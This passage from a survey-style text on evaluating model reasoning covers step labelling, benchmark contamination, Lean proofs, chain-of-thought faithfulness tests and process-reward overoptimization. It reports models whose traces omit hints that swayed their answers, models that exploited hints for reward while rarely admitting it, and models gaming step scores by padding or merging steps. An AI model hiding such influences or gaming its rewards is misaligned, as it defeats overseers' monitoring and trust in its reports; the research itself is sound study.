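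The amount of detail in a reasoning trace also matters. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026) had one model split traces into small steps and grade each step. The original traces scored 94.3% for validity. Summarized versions with the same final answers scored 87.3%, although their utility rose from 84.5% to 90.5%. Langner and colleagues attribute the drop in validity to the judge treating omitted steps as gaps in the logic. Summarizing may also have introduced some real errors, but in either case, comparing the validity scores of a terse model and a wordy one would be unfair.

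People who label steps don't always agree on when a missing justification counts as an error. The labels for *LeanPRM* (2026), a verifier for mathematical proofs, mark the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. During training, the number of ProcessBench solutions in which the verifier flagged a step before the official first error rose from 158 to 379. The difference in standards could explain this increase, but nobody has audited the early flags to check.

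Some labels are also more subjective than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching documents. In an audit of its step labels, agreement with the original labels was high for steps that gave an answer (κ = 0.82) but close to chance for intermediate reasoning steps (κ = 0.12), where the labeller had to decide whether the step provided useful new information. The estimate for reasoning steps is rough because they made up only 10% of the audit.

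### False starts

Suppose a reasoning model writes "4 × 24 = 86. Wait, that's wrong, it's 96," and goes on to the correct answer. The trace is faulty under the first-error rule, even though it is a sound proof without the abandoned line. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a step the model later corrects will score badly on both validity and utility.

In one trace published by Pathak and colleagues, a model is asked for the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132, increased by 11. It first finds a factor of 4 and gets 15, then notices a contradiction, works out that the factor is 12 and correctly answers 23. The judge gives it 2 out of 5 on all four criteria. The low marks for clarity and efficiency are fair, since the model repeats a calculation several times. But the low mark for logic penalizes the model for checking its work, and a model that had guessed 12 and moved on might have scored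 higher.

Evaluators judge steps more accurately when they have access to later steps. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report that a version of their evaluator without this access placed the first error at the wrong step in 37.6% of cases. With access, the figure fell to 15.7%, largely because the evaluator no longer mistook productive detours for errors. Finished traces already contain the later steps, but scoring a step while the model is still writing requires generating the rest of the trace first, which takes more computing time.

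Errors that the model explicitly withdraws, and that no later step relies on, should count when the score measures efficiency or reliability, but not when it measures whether the final argument is sound. A single validity score can't serve both purposes, so evaluators have to state which rule they used.

### Judging a stronger model

A judge can find errors in solutions it couldn't have written, because checking an argument is often easier than inventing it. But the doctoral-level annotators who checked solutions for ProcessBench hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, and the team had to give them reference solutions.

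A judge that is given a reference solution depends on that solution being correct. For example, a judge given the experts' faulty solutions from TheoPhysEval could have rejected correct derivations by GPT-6 Astra.

The available tests don't show how well judges do with models stronger than themselves. On ProcessBench, o1-mini judged solutions by models that were mostly much weaker at mathematics. The Filtered Reasoning Score covers models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and its judge saw the correct answers. The tests do show that accuracy falls as problems get harder. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 88.0 on GSM8K solutions and 61.3 on Omni-MATH. A stronger model's errors are also likely to be subtler. Evidence from PRMBench indicates that weak evaluators tend to approve what they don't understand, so they would probably overrate such a model's reasoning.

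### Contamination in tests of evaluators

All the problems in ProcessBench come from public test sets, including MATH, which Qwen2.5 models had partly memorized. A judge that has memorized a problem's answer can identify a solution as faulty without reading the steps if the final answer is wrong, as it is in 1,700 (77%) of ProcessBench's 2,221 faulty solutions. The judge would still have to locate the first error to score well. The 521 faulty solutions with correct answers are a better test, because having memorized the answer would only mislead the judge. ProcessBench and its labels have also been public since December 2024, so newer models may have trained on them.

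Verifiers can have a more direct advantage if they were trained on problems that appear in the benchmark. PRM800K includes solutions to most of the MATH test problems. Zheng and colleagues removed the problems that also appear in ProcessBench before training their own verifier, but other developers may not. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes a verifier trained on about 200,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, which also supply part of ProcessBench.

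The overlap is greater for PRMBench, which consists of altered solutions from PRM800K's training and test sets. A verifier trained on PRM800K may have seen the correct original and learned that every step in it is good. This could help it detect the inserted error, or lead it to approve the altered solution because it resembles the original. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison. GPRM's training included difficult examples from PRM800K, so its score of 74.6 isn't reliable evidence of progress.

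Some papers also tune evaluators on the test. A verifier that outputs a number needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. For three of the methods it compares, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on ProcessBench's MATH problems. A single threshold can't carry much information about a thousand solutions, but tuning it on the test matters because the right threshold for a new set of problems is unknown.

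It isn't clear how many points contamination adds to these scores. As with ordinary benchmarks, the remedy is new problems with new solutions and labels. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues did part of this by testing their verifier on questions from science and mathematics exams published after their models' pretraining data was collected. The verifier picked a correct solution from 100 attempts for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. It was therefore able to choose good answers to problems it could not have memorized, but the exam questions had no step labels, so the test didn't measure whether it could also find the errors.

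## Checking reasoning steps by program or formal proof

Verifiers and judge models only estimate whether a step is correct. An ordinary program can determine this for some kinds of step, and it needs no training data that could leak.

### Steps that a program can settle

Arithmetic is the simplest thing to check. A calculator can redo the multiplication in "8 × 12 = 86" and reject the step, but it checks only the equation. In the faulty trace about Beth's cookies, the calculations 4 + 2 = 6, 6 × 12 = 72 and 72 ÷ 12 = 6 are all correct, so a calculator would pass every step, even though the trace uses a wrong operation and a wrong number of people. A program can find these two errors only by comparing the steps with the problem.

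Constraint puzzles have exact clues, so a program can check whether a reasoning step follows from them or is merely consistent with them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal live in three houses in a row, and Ben lives directly to the left of Ana. A program can list all six arrangements and keep the two that fit the clue, Ben-Ana-Cal and Cal-Ben-Ana. The step "Cal doesn't live in the middle" is true in both, so it follows from the clue. "Ben lives in the first house" is true in only one, so it is valid under the loose definition, which requires only consistency with the clue, but not under the strict one.

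When an AI agent's trace includes a claim about a tool's result, such as that a test suite passed, a program can rerun the recorded command and compare the output. This works only for actions that are safe to repeat and give the same result each time. A payment isn't safe to repeat, and a stock price may have changed since the first lookup.

### Proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. It takes definitions, a theorem statement and a proof, and expands the proof into elementary logical steps. A small program called the kernel then verifies that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, and that the result is exactly the stated theorem. Readers therefore don't have to trust the proof's author, though they still need to look for deliberate gaps, because an author can write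 `sorry` in place of a missing proof or add their own axioms. Readers can find these gaps by having Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on.

Lean can't tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Suppose 16 people share 100 cookies equally, and a model answers that each gets 6. It could support the answer with this theorem:

```
theorem cookies_each : 100 / 16 = 6 := rfl
```

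The word `rfl` makes Lean compute both sides and check that they are equal. Lean accepts the proof, although the correct answer is 6.25, because by default it treats these numbers as natural numbers, for which division drops the remainder. The theorem is true, but it uses a different kind of division from the one that gives 6.25.

Misplacing a phrase can do more damage. The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that, for any positive integers *k* and *d*, there is a number *N* such that, for every odd *n* greater than *N*, all the digits of *n*ᵏ in base 2*n* are greater than *d*. A careless translator might write that for every odd *n* there is an *N* such that, if *n* is greater than *N*, the digits are greater than *d*. *N* can then depend on *n*, and choosing *N* = *n* makes the condition "*n* is greater than *N*" false, so the statement is true whatever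 the digits are.

Lean checking measures the share of formal statements for which a model produces an accepted proof. Guessing can't raise this score much, even over many attempts, because random text is almost never a valid proof. Contamination can still raise it, because a memorized proof is as valid as one the model worked out.

A rejected proof is weaker evidence about a model's reasoning than an accepted one. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof or Bluff?* that Lean can reject mostly correct reasoning over a minor error, and that formal languages make little use of a model's skill with ordinary language. The machine-checked proofs of open problems in 2026 show that the strongest systems can overcome this obstacle, but a low Lean score may still reflect poor knowledge of Lean more than poor mathematical ability.

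### Grade-school problems with checkable traces

A program can check every step of a solution to a word problem if it also generated the problem and recorded how the quantities depend on each other. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to measure how often a correct answer comes with a valid trace. Its problems come from iGSM, a synthetic benchmark in the style of GSM8K. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

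One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has. It states that each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), that the marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and that each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. It also mentions walruses, which are irrelevant. The reference trace goes as follows:

1. Ilea per manatee: *w* = 18.
2. Manatees in the marsh: *A* = 3 + *w* = 21.
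3. Salivary glands per manatee: *Q* = *A* = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: *m* = *Q* + *w* = 39, which leaves 16.
5. Organs in the marsh: *z* = *A* × *m* = 336, which leaves 14.

The program first has to be able to parse the trace. The trace is then valid if it passes four checks:

- It defines every name before using it.
- Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem's structure prescribes.
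- The arithmetic is correct.
- The trace ends with the quantity in the question.

The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. They trained the main model only on valid traces without unnecessary steps, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including levels harder than any in training.

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with a valid trace | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a valid trace |
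|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 99.5% | 49 | 41% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 92.5% | 686 | 19% |
| 21 | 3,185 | 87.5% | 911 | 13% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 78.6% | 1,320 | 11% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 68.4% | 1,720 | 6% |

At 23 operations, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid derivation as problems move beyond the training range. This is true mainly because the model made more mistakes. Invalid traces rose from 1% of all traces at 15 operations to 58% at 23, while the share of invalid traces that still reached the right answer stayed at about a third from 20 operations upwards.

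The share is as high as a third partly because of how iGSM works. With only 23 possible answers, errors often cancel by chance. About 15% of the problems have the answer 0, and multiplying by zero erases any earlier mistake. Problems with a wider range of answers would probably hide fewer errors.

The meaning of "invalid" matters too. The next table sorts the invalid traces behind right answers by their fault.

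| Fault | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace doesn't parse | 1 | 54 | 352 |
| A step uses the wrong quantities but gets the right value | 14 | 130 | 234 |
| A step gets a wrong value that doesn't affect the answer | 5 | 67 | 143 |
| Other | 0 | 5 | 21 |

Some of these faults are minor, such as a trace that failed to parse because it used a capital *U* after defining only a lowercase *u*. The checker also rejects some sound reasoning. In the manatee problem, it would reject *m* = *A* + *w*, although the problem states that *Q* and *A* are equal. Steps with a wrong value are the clearest errors, and the share of right answers containing one rose from 0.1% at 15 operations to 6% at 23. The rise therefore also appears under a more lenient standard, but the 31.6% figure depends on a strict one.

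The checker is also too lenient in some ways. It ignores how a step combines its quantities, so a trace can pass and still give a wrong answer. All 20 such traces at 15 operations, and 124 of the 132 at 20 operations, multiplied the right numbers in the wrong pairs.

None of the invalid traces that reached right answers were invalid because of arithmetic errors. In every step that used the wrong quantities, checking the equations with a calculator would have found no error, as in the example of Beth's cookies. At 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces could be caught only by comparing them with the problem.

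The share of right answers that had a valid trace was similar in two other training runs, at 68% and 71%. iGSM's creators reported both a right answer and a valid trace on 76.8% of the hardest problems, compared with 39.7% here, so a better-trained model might show a smaller gap between right answers and valid traces.

### Useful traces that are never valid

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. One model, trained on traces that belonged to other problems, never wrote a valid trace but correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range. A second model, trained to answer without a trace, scored 88%, so the borrowed traces contributed nothing and the first model must have solved the shorter problems without them. The first model's accuracy fell to 20% on problems with 15 operations.

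Another model learned from traces in which the words and numbers in the first 30% of sentences had been scrambled. None of the traces it produced passed the checker, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model with no trace. A trace can therefore help a model find the answer even if nobody could follow it as a derivation. The traces weren't meaningless, though, because the later sentences were still well formed.

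iGSM's creators had taken the lack of unnecessary steps in a model's solutions as evidence that the model plans which quantities it needs. But in training, the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain. A final experiment kept the text and asked about a different quantity. The share of correct solutions that contained unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant sentences. Most of the extra steps led towards the answer to the original question. The model still left out unneeded steps most of the time, so the result weakens the evidence for planning but does not rule planning out.

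Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from such small models to the leading ones. But their results show that valid training traces and right answers together don't guarantee valid traces on harder problems.

### The case for mechanical checks

Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should use mechanical checks wherever possible, instead of judging whether a trace looks plausible. Validity matters especially when people use the trace itself, for example to teach students or to find a fault in an agent, because one bad step can cause harm even if the answer is right. They accept rubric grading as a fallback but consider it weaker evidence.

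They sort claims about reasoning into levels. At level 0, researchers report only answers. At level 1, they also publish traces without testing them, and at level 2 they measure validity. For *N* problems, let *v*ⱼₜ be 1 if step *t* of solution *j* passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let *T*ⱼ be the number of steps. The two measures are

step validity rate = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (1/*T*ⱼ) Σₜ *v*ⱼₜ

verified solution rate = (1/*N*) Σⱼ Πₜ *v*ⱼₜ.

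The step validity rate is the share of valid steps in each solution, averaged across solutions, while the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is valid. If one ten-step solution is sound and another has one invalid step, the step validity rate is 95% and the verified solution rate is 50%. Adding ten trivial but true steps to the flawed solution would raise the step validity rate to 97.5% and leave the verified solution rate unchanged. However, the verified solution rate excludes any solution that contains a false start.

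Nwadike and colleagues answer three objections. Some researchers would rather measure reasoning inside the model, but outsiders have no access to the internals of most leading models. Others object that the written steps may not reflect the computation behind the answer. Nwadike and colleagues reply that how well the steps reflect it should be measured and improved, but is a separate question from whether the steps are valid. The third objection is that real reasoning requires an internal model of the world. They reply that mathematics, logic and constraint puzzles follow explicit rules and don't depend on experience of the physical world.

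Mechanical checks work best in the fields named in the last reply, which limits the proposal. In other fields, level 2 allows a judge model to apply a rubric, so two papers could both report "verified" traces when one used a proof checker and the other used a model's opinion. Mechanical checks also differ in how much they cover, as the iGSM results show. A validity score is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which errors their checker can detect.

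### People grading olympiad proofs

Experts can grade proofs written in ordinary language, without translating them into Lean. Shortly after the 2025 USAMO, Petrov and colleagues gave its six problems to 11 reasoning models. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experienced competitors graded each solution out of 7 points. Leading models already matched top contestants on tests such as the AIME, which require only a final answer. On the USAMO, an updated DeepSeek-R1 had the best total, 12.6 out of 42. Three other models scored between 8.0 and 10.3, and the remaining seven scored 2.0 or less.

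USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so part of the gap comes from difficulty rather than the need for a proof. But the graders found faults that a final-answer test would miss. Models called crucial steps trivial, or saw a pattern in small cases and claimed it held in general without proving it. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem. On one problem, QwQ correctly found that all even numbers work, then boxed only the number 2 as its answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this error to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

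They also tested whether judge models could replace the human graders. Even with a grading scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 0.9. The grades from o4-mini were closer to the human ones, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. These findings are a reason for caution about newer results without human graders, such as the score of 36 out of 42 that LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists for MiniMax M3, based on the lower of two judge models' grades.

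Models soon improved on the low scores of 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the models of March 2025 already had much of what they needed for these problems, and that later results realized this potential. That summer, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which also requires full proofs. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese company RedNote, scored all 42 points in July 2026. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports a perfect score for Huawei's system as well.

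Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that the companies received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam, that RedNote's system worked without human help, and that the IMO's organizers graded its solutions. The timing makes leaked solutions an unlikely explanation, and the organizers' grading is far better than an answer key at catching unsound proofs that reach the right answer.

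Research problems were harder. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in June that the best model solved 6 of 10 problems in First Proof, a set of new research-level problems with solutions graded by mathematicians. AI agents have since solved several famous open problems.

### What a verified proof leaves unchecked

Neither Lean nor an olympiad grader usually checks the trace that led to a proof. Petrov and colleagues removed the models' thinking before passing the solutions to the graders. Lean's kernel receives only the finished proof, which a model may have reached after many failed attempts. Suppose a model writes the faulty trace about Beth's cookies, arrives at 6 and adds the theorem 4 × 24 / 16 = 6. Lean will accept the theorem despite the two errors in the trace, because the theorem is true and `rfl` proves it by direct calculation.

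A valid final proof is enough for someone who only needs the result, but the model may have relied on a false idea in its trace that the proof avoids. This matters if the trace is supposed to show how well the model reasons. An evaluator could translate each step of the trace into Lean and check it separately, but the translator might repair a bad step or misstate a good one, so someone would have to compare every formal step with the original.

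Most everyday reasoning doesn't have exact rules or agreed premises to check against. Someone deciding whether to take a job in another city might reason that the higher salary will more than cover the rent, that the work will be more interesting and that their children will settle in. A program can check the arithmetic, but the other two steps are predictions that may be sensible without following from anything already known. Anyone translating the argument into Lean would have to add these predictions as assumptions, and Lean would confirm only that the conclusion follows if they are true.

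## Whether written steps reflect the computation, and what happens when step scores are optimized

A trace can be valid even if it played no part in producing the answer. A model that has memorized that each person gets 6 cookies can still write "8 dozen is 96, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6", and verifiers, judges and proof checkers would all accept it. Finding out whether the model used these steps requires an experiment on the model, not a closer reading of the text.

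### Changing the trace to see if the answer changes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran such experiments on a 175-billion-parameter chat model. They collected 100 traces for each question from eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The traces had four sentences on average. The model then had to answer again after one of four changes:

1. Early answering: the researchers cut the trace off partway through.
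2. Adding a mistake: another model put an error into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.
3. Paraphrasing: another model reworded the beginning of the trace, and the original model continued from there.
4. Filler tokens: a row of dots replaced the whole trace.

In one example, the model's answer clearly depended on an altered sentence in its trace. In the problem, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. After the 24% in the trace was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

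To summarize the early-answering results, the researchers plotted how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full trace against how much of the trace it had seen. The area over this curve is 0 if the answer never changes, and it is larger the later the model settles on its final answer. They calculated a similar area for the results with added mistakes. The table shows five of the eight benchmarks.

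| Benchmark | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% on OpenBookQA and ARC, so on those two benchmarks the model's answer was usually in effect fixed before it wrote the trace. Such traces can still be correct, just as someone who knows at once that ice floats can still give the right reason.

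An unchanged answer after an added mistake is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the trace, or it may have corrected the mistake, as current reasoning models often do. About a fifth of the inserted "mistakes" may also not have been plausible mistakes.

The other two tests gave more reassuring results. Dots didn't raise accuracy, so the benefit of a trace didn't come only from extra computing time. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy, which counts against the model having hidden useful information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues point out that nobody knows the model's actual reasoning, so each test can rule out only one way of being unfaithful.

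### Planting a hint

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes another kind of test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. They added text to the prompt that favoured a particular answer. The models gave that answer more often, but their traces didn't mention the added text.

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. They counted only the cases where a hint had changed the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

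Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, the newest from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained only 7% of the variation between models.

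These rates depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a second method that searched the trace for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
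| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading program expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the most acknowledged hint according to the key phrases and panel, but the second least acknowledged according to Sonnet 4. This is probably because the key phrases match any mention of the professor, while Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the argument depended on the professor's opinion. The two methods also rank models differently. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by key phrases and panel (98.9%) but seventh according to Sonnet 4 (68.3%).

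DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in this experiment, compared with 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A rate from one set of hints therefore can't serve as a general measure of a model's honesty.

Some of the switches may also have been chance. Moving the target option to position A, which added no text, produced a switch in only 3% of runs, while the hint about a previous answer did so in 11%. If about 3% of answers would have switched after any small change to the prompt, then that hint didn't cause more than a quarter of the switches that followed it, and in those cases the model had no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

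Young also found that key phrases about the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, and interpreted the difference as suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are usually short summaries that omit most of the trace. Under either explanation, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A few sentences can't list everything that influenced an answer, so the steps in a trace may be a real part of the computation even if the trace leaves out the hint.

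They tested three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80% of the traces failed the hint test. But when the researchers replaced these traces with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. They also trained the model to forget the content of one step and checked whether the answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way contained a step that affected the answer. Mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect from its effect through the written steps, showed that a trace can carry some of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

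Their other argument relies on faithful@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that single traces are merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent traces. Someone who reads a single trace from such a model will usually find no mention of the hint. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra traces hardly raised faithful@*k*.

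### Do long problems force a model to use its steps?

Another reply to the hint experiments is that a model can answer their questions without writing anything down, since copying a suggested letter takes no calculation. Long problems are different because a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence before writing the next token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

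The addition experiments by Lanham and colleagues support this. They gave models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and compared the answers with and without a trace. The trace changed the answer more often on harder sums for a given model size, and less often in larger models for a given sum. In the iGSM experiments, too, even a partly scrambled trace helped a model solve long problems.

But as those scrambled traces show, a model can need its trace even when the trace is invalid. A model also needs written steps only for calculations it can't do internally. A hint can affect which approach the model tries without appearing anywhere in a long and otherwise accurate calculation. As models improve, they can do more without writing it down, so a problem that forces one model to use its steps may not force the next.

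### Which claims need faithfulness

Many claims about reasoning don't depend on how the model arrived at its answer.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This derivation proves the answer | Validity |
| The model can write sound derivations for new problems of this kind | Validity, tested on new problems |
| The model reached the answer by this method | Faithfulness |
| The professor's opinion did not affect the answer | Faithfulness, and a trace that leaves out no important influence |
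| Reading traces will reveal when a model cheats | Traces that reveal cheating, even if they are incomplete in other ways |

A developer can predict how a model will do on new problems by testing it on some, which is more direct than establishing how it solved the old ones. Faithfulness matters when people use the trace to explain or monitor the model. But Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that traces can remain very useful for monitoring even if they don't match the computation exactly.

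But traces may be least informative in the cases that matter most for monitoring. In experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but Young reports that they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### How a learned score fails under pressure

A step metric can also stop working because developers train models to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect with reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. These models score whole responses to general requests, not reasoning steps.

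Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to supply the "true" reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimized responses against the smaller models and measured how the true reward changed.

They measured the amount of optimization by how far the new distribution of responses had moved from the original one. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of log(*p*_new/*p*_original) over the new responses. If a program samples *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true reward, relative to the original model, followed

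*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for the best of *n* responses

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimization method. α represents the initial gain and β the damage from exploiting the reward model's errors. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and the second at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 4 responses gives a true reward of 0.64. The true reward peaks at 1.00 with about 150 responses and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, even though the chosen response's learned score keeps rising.

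Gao and colleagues proposed the first formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true reward and delayed its decline. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping training early.

The normally distributed noise assumed in the earlier calculation can't explain this fall, because with such noise a higher score always implies higher expected skill. Gao and colleagues note that a decline requires a different kind of noise or one of the other mechanisms behind Goodhart's law.

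Later work extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, related the peak to the amount of training data. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

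√min(log *M*, *K*).

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The safe amount of optimization therefore grows very slowly with more data. These experiments also used a large reward model in place of people.

### Process reward models as training rewards

Developers have good reason to want step scores in training, because rewarding only the final answer reinforces flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer and gives no credit to good steps in a failed attempt. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, but doesn't test, that this kind of reward teaches models to guess an answer and check it instead of deriving it, since both approaches earn the same reward.

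The DeepSeek-R1 team tried process reward models early in the project and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, lists the team's reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning the model finds ways to score well without doing the task better. Finally, retraining the reward model complicates the process.

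DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training rewards came only from fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model. Step scores were therefore not necessary for a large gain in answer accuracy, though this result doesn't show how sound the steps were.

Other teams have documented the kind of reward hacking that DeepSeek feared. It happens partly because step scores must be combined into one overall reward, and a model can exploit every simple way of combining them. Suppose a verifier scores a solution's two steps at 0.9 and 0.3. The model could raise the sum or average by adding eight trivial steps that each score 1. It could raise the minimum or product by merging everything into one long step that scores 0.6.

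| Rule for combining scores | Original two steps | Eight trivial steps added | Merged into one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 9.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Padding a solution with extra steps raises its score under the first two rules, and merging steps raises it under the last two. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models wrote more and more steps when the reward included the average step score, and ended up writing single-step solutions under another rule that had no penalty to prevent this. Without limits on format, models also learned to append extra solutions, even when the reward was only the verifier's overall verdict.

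*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write "thinking" steps instead of solving the problem, because the verifier scored such steps highly and the training method added up the scores. The paper proposes judging a solution by its worst step, so that good steps can't compensate for a bad one. However, it also reports that responses collapsed to one very long step when training compared each step's score with an average from other responses. In a run with doubled process rewards, accuracy collapsed after 365 training steps.

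AI agents that edit video provide the clearest parallel to the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that the process reward kept rising throughout training, but the reward for the finished task began to fall after update 30. The agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem, since the agents could benefit from step scores early on, before they had learned to exploit them.

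Some remedies target only one way of gaming the score. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching human ones. They report that the model began to repeat identical critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. They then made the scorer check for repetition first. PRIME is a more general approach. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it derives step rewards from the correctness of final answers and the model's own attempts, so nobody has to label the steps. But such rewards measure whether a step helps reach a correct answer more than whether the step is valid.

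Process rewards are therefore usable if developers limit their weight, combine them carefully and keep checking the final result. Even then, the verifier's score is not a trustworthy measurement after training, because a model trained against a verifier will tend to score well with it. Any claim that the model's steps have improved needs evidence from a different checker, such as human graders or a program.

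Developers can keep a metric independent by leaving it out of the reward. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with checkable rewards and assessed the quality of its traces separately. They used a judge model to compare the traces' clarity, trained a weaker model on the traces to see how much it could learn, and counted the tokens in correct traces. Developers can still overfit to such metrics by using them to choose among models, but the model isn't trained directly against them. The three metrics don't establish that every step is valid.

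### Does improving one faithfulness metric improve the others?

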